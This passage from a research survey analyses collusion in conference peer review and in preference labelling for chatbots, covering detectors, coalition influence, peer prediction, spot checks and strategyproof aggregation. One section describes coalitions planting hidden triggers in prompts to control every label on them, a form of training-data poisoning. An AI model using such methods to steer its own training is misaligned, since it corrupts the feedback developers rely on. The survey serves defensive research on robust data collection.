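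Xing and Brian tested smaller groups and a wider range of disguises. They simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers, 5% of them colluders, because no conference publishes all the data they needed. They set each of four kinds of detector to flag at most 5% of honest reviewers:

- The bid test looks for eager bids on papers unlike the reviewer's other choices.
- The density test looks for clusters of reviewers who bid on each other's papers.
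- The cycle test counts the authors with whom a reviewer has exchanged bids.
- The text test looks for assignments that match the reviewer's expertise unusually badly.

These are the F1 scores:

| Colluders' strategy | Bid test | Density test | Cycle test | Text test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 0.000 | 0.069 | 0.156 | 0.047 |
| Pair with cover bids | 0.000 | 0.164 | 0.322 | 0.030 |
| Ring of three | 0.079 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.049 |
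| Ring with cover bids and a manipulated text match | 0.127 | 0.216 | 0.115 | 0.063 |

In a ring of three, the first member bids on the second's paper, the second on the third's, and the third on the first's. No two members bid on each other's papers, so the cycle test's score falls from 0.156 to 0.032. Searching for cycles of three raises it to 0.248, but a ring of four then scores only 0.106. Searching for longer cycles also flags more honest reviewers. About 7% of honest reviewers have a cycle of two in their bids, but 18% have a cycle of up to four people.

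Colluders can place cover bids, which are extra bids on similar papers, to make the bid on a partner's paper look ordinary to the bid test. This makes them easier for the cycle test to find, because some cover bids happen to be on papers whose authors have bid on the colluder's own paper, which creates additional two-cycles. Four cover bids for every collusive bid raise the cycle test's score from 0.156 to 0.322. Eight raise it to 0.416 and also make the colluder less likely to get the partner's paper. Cover bids were also unnecessary in this simulation. The partners worked on similar topics, so their bids already looked natural, and the bid test caught no simple pairs.

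This effect depends on where the organisers set the threshold. The cycle test counts whole exchanges, so it can flag reviewers with at least one, including 7% of honest reviewers, or those with at least two, including only about 1%. To keep the false positive rate under 5%, it has to require two. Members of a simple pair have only one exchange, so the test misses most of them unless cover bids add a second. If organisers accept a false positive rate of 10%, the test can flag a single exchange. The best score against simple pairs then rises to 0.567, slightly above the 0.551 for pairs with cover bids. However, if the test catches every pair, about 60% of the people it flags are honest.

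The collusion does limited damage to the conference as a whole, which makes it harder to notice. Joining a colluding pair raised the chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. When 5% of reviewers used the most elaborate strategy, 70 honest papers lost their places, but the average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations because most of the papers that gained or lost places were close to the acceptance threshold. Comparing overall quality from year to year would therefore not reveal the collusion.

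### Searching the scores

Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, ignore the bids and examine what the reviewers did. They borrow the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) principle from auction theory, which measures a participant's influence by recalculating the outcome without them. Their three tests use only scores and authorship:

| Test | What it measures | Group size for reliable detection |
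|---|---|---|
| Promotion | How many fewer of the group's papers the conference would accept without the group's reviews | About 50 |
| Suppression | How much outsiders' average scores would rise without the group's reviews | About 20 |
| Disagreement | How much reviewers of the group's papers differ | 80 or more |

Suppose an outsider's paper has scores of 7, 6 and 3, and a member of the suspected group gave the 3. Removing that score raises the average from 5.33 to 6.50, which adds 1.17 to the group's suppression total. The researchers calculate the same total for 200 random groups of the same size, and flag the suspected group if at most one of them has a total at least as high.

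The group sizes in the table come from tests on scores from ICLR's 2021 conference, which had 2,594 papers and 10,022 reviews. The conference does not reveal who reviewed what, so the researchers assigned the reviews to authors at random, then altered the scores of a simulated group. Detection was nearly perfect for some groups of about 20 that marked down outsiders' papers. Twenty people who each write three or four reviews produce 60 to 80, so even small markdowns add up. Under the simulation's probabilities, only one or two of those reviews would be of other members' papers. The suppression test therefore missed groups of every size that inflated their own members' scores but scored outsiders honestly.

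Subtle manipulation was also harder to find. In a second dataset with 136 reviewers, the suppression test detected only larger groups when members shifted each score by just a tenth of the scale or cheated only half the time. The disagreement test never worked on that dataset. One reason is that a large group in a small pool can supply most of the reviews of its own papers, leaving few honest scores to disagree with.

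All these results depend on the investigator already suspecting the right people. To find unknown groups, Rabinovitz and colleagues cluster reviewers by research interests and institution, then add or remove people when doing so makes a group look more suspicious. They tested this on groups that both promoted their own papers and marked down others. A broad list combining the results of all three tests included about 80% of colluders, but only about 55% of the people on it were colluders. For small groups, the broad list still contained about 150 reviewers, so a ring of 20 could make up at most 13% of it. They also made a stricter list of people flagged by at least two tests. For larger groups, over 90% of the people on it were colluders, but it included only about 20% of the groups' members.

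### Why the two studies disagree

Xing and Brian's detectors mostly examine bids, but many honest specialists also bid on each other's papers. Rabinovitz and colleagues examine scores, where the manipulation takes effect. But their best results also depend on larger groups, more aggressive tactics and a correct list of suspects to start with. Their tests would probably miss a pair that trades favours and treats everyone else honestly.

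A rough calculation with Xing and Brian's figures shows why. Their colluders add two points to a score on a ten-point scale, while honest scores vary around a paper's quality with a standard deviation of 1.2. An honest reviewer would therefore score a paper at least two points above the other two reviewers' average about 9% of the time. A colluding pair produces at most two inflated reviews at a conference, too few to distinguish from chance.

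Over ten such reviews, an average excess of two points would be more than four standard errors above zero. The repeated trades that sustain a partnership therefore also provide evidence of it, if someone can combine the records. Rabinovitz and colleagues recommend combining data from several conferences, but partners who move between conferences that don't share data would avoid this check.

### Banning exchanges and randomizing assignments

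AAAI's 2027 conference will use both bids and scores as evidence. It will prevent all two-cycles that result from mutual bids in its main assignment rounds, discourage other two-cycles, and audit the scores in any that remain. In Xing and Brian's simulation, however, banning two-cycles reduced a pair's chance of getting a desired assignment only from 31% to 26%, and it had almost no effect on rings of three. The ban applies only when both partners get each other's papers. If only one does, that partner can inflate the score now and have the favour returned at a later conference.

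Randomized assignment keeps reviewers from being sure they will get the papers they want. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) sets a maximum probability for each pairing of a reviewer with a paper. Its algorithm finds the probabilities that give the best expected match quality within those limits, then uses them to draw an assignment at random. With a cap of 50%, a paper that needs three reviewers must have at least six candidates, and no bid can raise a candidate's chance above that. On data from ICLR 2018, this cap kept 90.8% of the best possible match quality.

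AAAI's 2026 conference combined randomization with penalties for two-cycles and for assigning past co-authors to the same paper. Cui and colleagues report that this method kept 97.2% of match quality in the first round and reduced bid-based two-cycles from 950 to zero. Bids still strongly influenced assignments, and at least half of the reviewers who had made a positive bid received only papers they had bid on.

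Xing and Brian found that a cap of 35% reduced the success of their strongest strategy from 67% to 31%, while honest reviewers kept 96.8% of their match quality. They identify a second benefit, which is that a colluder whose partner doesn't get the paper can't tell whether the partner bid and lost or never bid, because bids are private. The colluder therefore has to decide how many failures in a row to forgive.

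At a 67% success rate, an honest partner would fail three times in a row only 3.5% of the time, so ending the deal after three failures is reasonable. At 31%, this would happen 33% of the time. Keeping the risk of wrongly ending the deal below 10% would then require waiting for seven failures, but by then a partner could have profited from not bidding at seven conferences. In the model, only a limit of five or fewer deters this, so no limit satisfies both conditions. This result depends on the chosen risk, since colluders who accepted a 16% risk could still use a limit of five. They could also exchange screenshots of their bids, although a partner could forge one or change the bid afterwards.

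Xing and Brian recommend publishing the cap, because colluders who don't know about it may keep trusting each other. Solicited ratings on Community Notes similarly prevent a coalition from choosing where its members' ratings count.

Developers who collect preference labels could make agreements even harder to enforce by keeping individual labels private. Someone who pays annotators to favour one company's answers then couldn't check which pairs the annotators received or how they voted. This would not help against one person who controls all the accounts, because that person has no partners to monitor.

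## What a coalition can achieve while its ratings stay consistent

Colluders who trust each other, or one person who controls many accounts, can give false reports that are perfectly consistent with each other. Such a coalition's influence depends on what share of the reports it supplies and how far each one can stray before it looks unusual.

### False scores with no residual

Suppose honest annotators put A ahead of B by 0.8 in log-odds and B ahead of C by 0.5. A coalition makes up 20% of the annotators, and its members answer as if C's score were 3 points higher than it is. The developer records how strongly each person prefers one item and averages the results:

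| Comparison | Honest annotators | Coalition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B over C | 0.5 | −2.5 | −0.1 |
| A over C | 1.3 | −1.7 | 0.7 |
| Residual | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C has overtaken B, yet the first two averages still add up to the third. Raising C's score by any amount lowers "B over C" and "A over C" equally, so the change cancels out of the residual. Jiang and colleagues prove that the residual in HodgeRank is exactly the inconsistent part of the table. A table computed from any single set of scores therefore has no residual, whether the scores are true or false.

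If the developer records only who won and pools the votes, the cancellation is no longer exact. B's win rate against C falls from 62% to 51%, and a residual of 0.19 appears. The developer would need about 1,400 votes on each pair to distinguish that residual from chance at two standard errors. Even then, it would be weak evidence of manipulation, since two honest groups with different tastes produced a residual of 0.55 in an earlier example.

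A similar result holds for physical sensors. Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, study landowners who earn money for storing carbon in soil. Drying the soil before a measurement makes most sensor models overestimate the carbon. In their model, sensor i reports

Yᵢ = θ + αᵢs + noise,

where θ is the true carbon, s is the amount of drying, and αᵢ is the sensor's sensitivity to drying. If every sensor has the same sensitivity, drying looks exactly like extra carbon. A payment rule that uses only the reports, and never pays an honest owner less for more carbon, can detect and deter drying only if the sensitivities differ. For example, if one reading rises by 1 and another by 3, extra carbon alone can't explain it.

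In tests with eight models on 37,280 European soil samples, methods that ignored drying overestimated carbon by up to 57%. The proposed method was nearly unbiased, though its power to detect drying was modest. Its guarantee also assumes that the people who submit the readings don't collude. For a chatbot, a developer would similarly need a second signal that real improvement and false votes affect differently. For example, if a model has really become better at programming, its code should pass more tests as well as win more votes.

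### How far the average can move

If a coalition supplies a share q of an item's ratings and rates it h points above the honest average, the mean rises by q × h. Suppose an outlier test flags anyone who rates an item more than 30 points above the honest average. A coalition that supplies 5% of the ratings can raise the mean by at most 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points without being flagged. The item can overtake only rivals that were less than 1.5 points ahead, or less than 3 points ahead if the coalition also rates the rival 30 points too low.

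Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators shifts mean ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. Half that shift would still be more than four times the coalition's. A developer who used that filter against a 5% coalition could remove honest people and distort the average more than the coalition did.

A coalition's influence on votes between two items is similarly limited. If 5% of voters always choose B, they can reverse a win for A only if A's share of the honest votes is below 52.6%.

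Collecting more votes doesn't protect a close contest from a coalition that grows in proportion to the number of voters. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) calculates the chance that a coalition of B voters can change the result of an election with n voters. Under many common voting rules, when voters' honest opinions favour the coalition most, this chance grows in proportion to B/√n until it levels off.

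If two chatbots are equally popular and 10,000 honest people vote, the margin is typically about 100 votes. Ten false votes for the loser would reverse the result about 8% of the time, and 100 would reverse it 68% of the time. A 5% coalition would have about 500 votes, so it would almost always decide the winner. But if honest people preferred one chatbot by 55% to 45%, its lead would be about 1,000 votes, and the same coalition would almost never change the winner.

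### Low turnout, narrow topics and hidden triggers

The 1.5-point limit depends on the coalition's share of the ratings on the target item, which can be much larger than its share of all accounts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 annotators belong to a coalition. If 20 honest people choose to rate answers about an obscure tax law and 20 coalition members do the same, the coalition supplies half the ratings and can move the mean by 15 points.

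If no honest person has rated an item, one account can set its score. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, show that neither a mean nor a median prevents this, and propose rules that limit each voter's effect on any item to a chosen amount L. A coalition of F voters can then move a score by at most F × L. One of their rules chooses the score z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θₙ|,

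where θₙ is voter n's rating and zero is a neutral starting score. With L = 2, one voter who rates a new item +40 moves it only to +2, and it takes 20 such voters to reach +40. Honest voters face the same limit, so a good item with few ratings stays near zero, much like a new note on Community Notes. The limit also applies per account, so it does little against someone who can open accounts cheaply.

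A coalition can't choose its targets when items are assigned at random, but it can still win a majority on some items by luck. If three annotators judge each item and 5% of annotators belong to the coalition, about 73 of every 10,000 items will have at least two members judging them. This would seldom help a coalition with one particular target, but it might help one that favoured a whole company.

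A coalition can avoid the limit entirely by using a hidden trigger. If only its members write prompts that contain the trigger, they supply every label on those prompts, even if the prompts make up less than 1% of the dataset.

### A coalition that copies an honest minority

Suppose 10% of annotators sincerely prefer cautious answers, and a coalition of the same size copies their behaviour, including how often they disagree with each other and which items they choose. A test that uses only the reports must then flag both groups at the same rate, so if it catches 80% of the coalition, it also flags 80% of the honest minority. More data won't help, because the two groups' reports don't differ systematically.

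By imitating a real minority, the coalition can make 10% look like 20%, but it can't promote answers that the minority would reject. A developer who surveyed a random sample of users might discover that cautious people were overrepresented among the annotators, without learning which annotators were only pretending to be cautious.

Copying only each person's individual habits is easier and still defeats any test that examines people one at a time. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates bidders in an auction who follow a shared random signal, so they tend to bid low together. Each bidder's own record looks exactly like an honest bidder's. A test of individual records with a 5% false positive rate therefore catches 5% of the colluders, however long the records are.

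Comparing pairs of bidders exposed the colluders in these simulations. But in real auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, bids from ordinary pairs were also closely correlated. To keep the false positive rate at 5% across 24 days of bids, Xu and colleagues needed a correlation threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. This was 20 to 32 times the threshold needed to allow for chance alone, and a longer record of bids would not lower it.

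They also found weak correlations between bidding agents built on the same language model, even though the agents never communicated. The correlation was 0.053 for two agents with the same model and almost zero for agents with different models. Annotators who consult the same chatbot might likewise make similar mistakes without coordinating.

In peer review, Jecmen and colleagues counted groups of honest reviewers who bid heavily on each other's papers. For many group sizes, these groups were as tightly connected as a colluding ring might be, so the bids within a ring could not identify it with confidence. *CABAL* (2026) simulates collusive bidding by forming rings from reviewers with similar expertise. Some detectors rank these reviewers as suspicious even when they bid honestly, so a detector can appear to find collusion in a test when it has only found shared expertise. Running the detector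 on the same reviewers before and after they start to collude would reveal this error.

### What outside information costs

To distinguish an honest minority from a perfect copy, a developer needs information that the reports don't contain.

| Information | How it helps | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified answers | Show which reports are false | Experts' time | Near-ties and matters of taste |
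| Identity | Shows that one person controls several accounts | Less privacy and fewer volunteers | Separate people who have made a deal |
| Interests | Show who gains from a higher score | Intrusive questions and staff to check the answers | Political motives and secret payments |
| Random assignment | Stops members from gathering on one target | Less choice and a worse match with expertise | Coalitions that are large everywhere |

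Identity records can reveal that seemingly separate participants share an operator. In the Ethereum data, Xu and colleagues traced 40 bidding identities to 23 operators. Grouping the identities by operator more than tripled a standard measure of market concentration, the sum of the squared market shares. Operating several identities was lawful there, so the researchers recommend counting independent decision-makers instead of trying to prove a conspiracy. A feedback platform could likewise give each operator one vote, regardless of intent.

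Random assignment can take little extra effort where an organisation already assigns the work, as AAAI's 2026 conference did. On a public leaderboard, people write their own prompts, so random assignment would mean collecting a different kind of vote.

### Peer prediction: paying for agreement

Peer prediction pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's, so it requires no verified answers. The simplest version pays two annotators whenever they agree, but both can then earn the full amount by always choosing the first answer. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, avoid this by rewarding only agreement that is specific to an item. With two possible answers, the payment is essentially

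agreement on the same item − agreement on different items.

Suppose the better answer comes first half the time, and so does the longer answer, but length says nothing about quality. Two annotators then earn the following on average:

| What both annotators do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on different items | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully, each right 80% of the time | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
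| Always choose the first answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always choose the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Shnayder and colleagues prove that no equilibrium pays more than honesty, where an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. The third row does not contradict this, because their proof assumes that each annotator has only one piece of information about an item, and real annotators can also see an answer's length without effort.

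Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that every peer-prediction method that works without advance knowledge of how honest reports vary will, in some settings, pay everyone more for coordinating on a signal that takes little effort to observe than for reading carefully. A coalition could use a shared list of targets as that signal. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) draws the general conclusion that a coalition will choose whatever reports earn it the most in total, true or not. Its methods resist collusion only under restrictions, for example on how the members coordinate or share money.

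*Carrot and Stick* (2024) adapts peer prediction to pairwise comparisons by using transitivity. An annotator who says that B beats C gets a bonus if a second annotator says that A beats C, and a penalty if a third says that A beats B. If B really is better than C, A should beat C more often than it beats B, so the bonus is more likely than the penalty. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that each annotator can expect to do best by being honest if the others are.

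The coalition that raised C's score also changes which reports the payment rewards. If everyone is honest, A beats C 79% of the time and beats B 69% of the time, so an annotator who correctly prefers B to C earns 0.10 on average. With the 20% coalition, A beats C only 66% of the time, so an honest annotator loses 0.03 on average for reporting that B beats C and would gain 0.03 by falsely reporting the opposite.

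Peer prediction can withstand larger coalitions when honest participants are more accurate. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) analyses the method of Shnayder and colleagues and finds that it can tolerate manipulators making up as much as half the population if honest participants are as accurate as possible. Under its formula, the limit would fall to a third if the best possible judge had a 10% rate for each kind of error and honest participants had a 30% rate. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate language models and also finds it more resistant when deceptive participants are a minority.

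*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) collects whole rankings and pays for agreement on the order of each pair, which allows more variation between people than *Carrot and Stick* does. In tests on simulated rankings and a dataset of sushi preferences, the payments still depended on the quality of the reports. This helps with careless annotators, but a coalition can also agree on a false ranking.

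Experiments with paid participants give mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite several studies in which people reported honestly and one in which they coordinated on uninformative answers. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes an experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in which people told the truth more often for flat pay than for peer-prediction payments.

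### Spot checks against trusted answers

Gao and colleagues compare peer prediction with a simpler method. A trusted person, such as a teaching assistant, judges a random sample of the items. Annotators earn a reward for matching the trusted judgment on those items and flat pay on the rest. Careful work is worthwhile if

p × (reward for careful work − reward for guessing) ≥ cost of effort,

where p is the chance of a check. Suppose each match earns $1, careful annotators match 80% of the time, guessers match 50%, and careful reading takes effort worth 6 cents. The developer then has to check 20% of the items. Honesty is the best choice whatever the other annotators do, because their reports don't affect the payment.

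The researchers prove that, for all the peer-prediction methods they examined, combining peer prediction with spot checks requires at least as many checks as using spot checks alone. In the example, annotators would earn 50 cents on unchecked items for always choosing the longer answer and only 18 cents for careful work. To make careful work pay better overall, the developer would have to check 61% of the items, because the checks must offset both this difference and the cost of effort.

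The result assumes that the trusted judgments are unbiased, that careful work improves an annotator's chance of matching them, and that annotators care only about the reward and the effort. The last assumption can fail for a coalition, because its members may have another source of income. In the example, an annotator who reports the opposite of an honest judgment matches 20% of the time instead of 80%, and so loses 12 cents on average. A company could outweigh that loss by paying more than 12 cents per false vote. On a near-tie, a false report is almost as likely to match as an honest one, so the annotator loses almost nothing by lying.

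Developers can raise the cost of lying by increasing the bonus or checking more items, especially those whose results someone has reason to influence. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies annotators who verify AI output, and uses hidden audit items to keep checking worthwhile for them. In simulations, annotators kept making an effort even when they responded to bonuses only 25–75% as strongly as the designers had assumed. However, these annotators were tempted only to save effort, not to promote a target.

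### Finding good items when most raters are dishonest

A few trusted ratings can also help a developer identify good items even when most raters are dishonest. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, assume that a fraction α of raters are reliable and that the rest may collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. A manager assigns items to raters at random and also rates some items. Reliable raters make independent errors and, on average, rank items in roughly the same order as the manager.

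The method looks for large groups of raters who favour the same items. The reliable raters should form one such group. If they make up 20% of the total, there can be at most five separate groups that large, and the manager's own ratings show which to trust. Without those ratings, dishonest raters could copy the reliable group's pattern of agreement but apply it to different items, and nobody could tell which group was reliable.

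The method aims to find the best fraction β of the items, with an average quality at most ε below the ideal selection. Ignoring constants, and with as many raters as items, it requires

1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings from each rater, and

ln(1/(αβε))/(βε²) ratings from the manager.

The paper's main achievement is that the number of ratings needed from each rater and from the manager doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. But both numbers can still be large. If 40% of raters are reliable and the manager wants the best 10% of items with an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formulas give about 1.6 million ratings per rater and 5,500 from the manager. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement for raters is probably higher than necessary. The theorem shows that an honest minority can be enough, but it doesn't give a practical number of ratings to collect.

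The definition of "reliable" also limits its use for preferences. A sincere rater whose ranking differs from the manager's counts as unreliable, just like a colluder. This makes sense when the goal is to find correct translations, but on political questions it would replace the crowd's opinion with the manager's.

### Removing the reason to lie

Under a strategyproof method, no annotator can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues trace the poor worst-case performance of strategyproof RLHF to a classic theorem about voting. In their setting, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person, regardless of what everyone else wants, or choose between two fixed options, even if nobody likes either.

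Their median-based method avoids this result by adding assumptions. It estimates how much each annotator values each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the behaviour that does best under cautious estimates. It assumes that satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features and that the model can adjust each feature independently. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with d features, k annotators and n comparisons each,

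gain from lying ≤ κ√(d/n)

loss of average satisfaction ≤ √(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n).

Here κ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the possible behaviours, and κ* measures how poorly they cover the best behaviour. Quadrupling the number of comparisons each person makes halves the possible gain from lying. The first part of the loss becomes small only when annotators greatly outnumber features. MultiPref had 227 annotators, whereas the reward models in the label-flipping experiments had thousands of features.

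*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* studies rules that settle each question by a separate vote. These rules are also strategyproof. One of them in effect follows a randomly chosen annotator on each question. It can lose almost all the attainable satisfaction in the worst case, when a few people care strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. On real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, it lost only a limited fraction of that satisfaction.

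Both papers define strategyproofness for one person who changes a report while everyone else's stay fixed. Two people may still gain by trading votes. Suppose a model can either adopt or avoid each of two features, and three annotators value them as follows:

| Annotator | Humour | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +3 | −1 |
| Ben | −1 | +3 |
| Cleo | −4 | −4 |

If all three are honest, both medians are −1 and the model avoids both features. Avoiding a feature reverses the sign of its value, so Ana and Ben each get −2 and Cleo gets +8. If Ana and Ben both claim to value both features at +3, the medians become +3 and the model adopts both. Ana and Ben each rise to +2, Cleo falls to −8, and total satisfaction drops from 4 to −4. Neither Ana nor Ben could have gained by lying alone. The same trade works under majority voting on each feature.

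*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats strategic feedback as a problem of designing the incentives, the sampling and the aggregation rule together. The vote trade shows why the aggregation rule alone may not be enough. If the developer keeps individual reports private, the deal depends on trust, because Ana could take Ben's vote for humour and still vote honestly against long answers, and Ben couldn't check.
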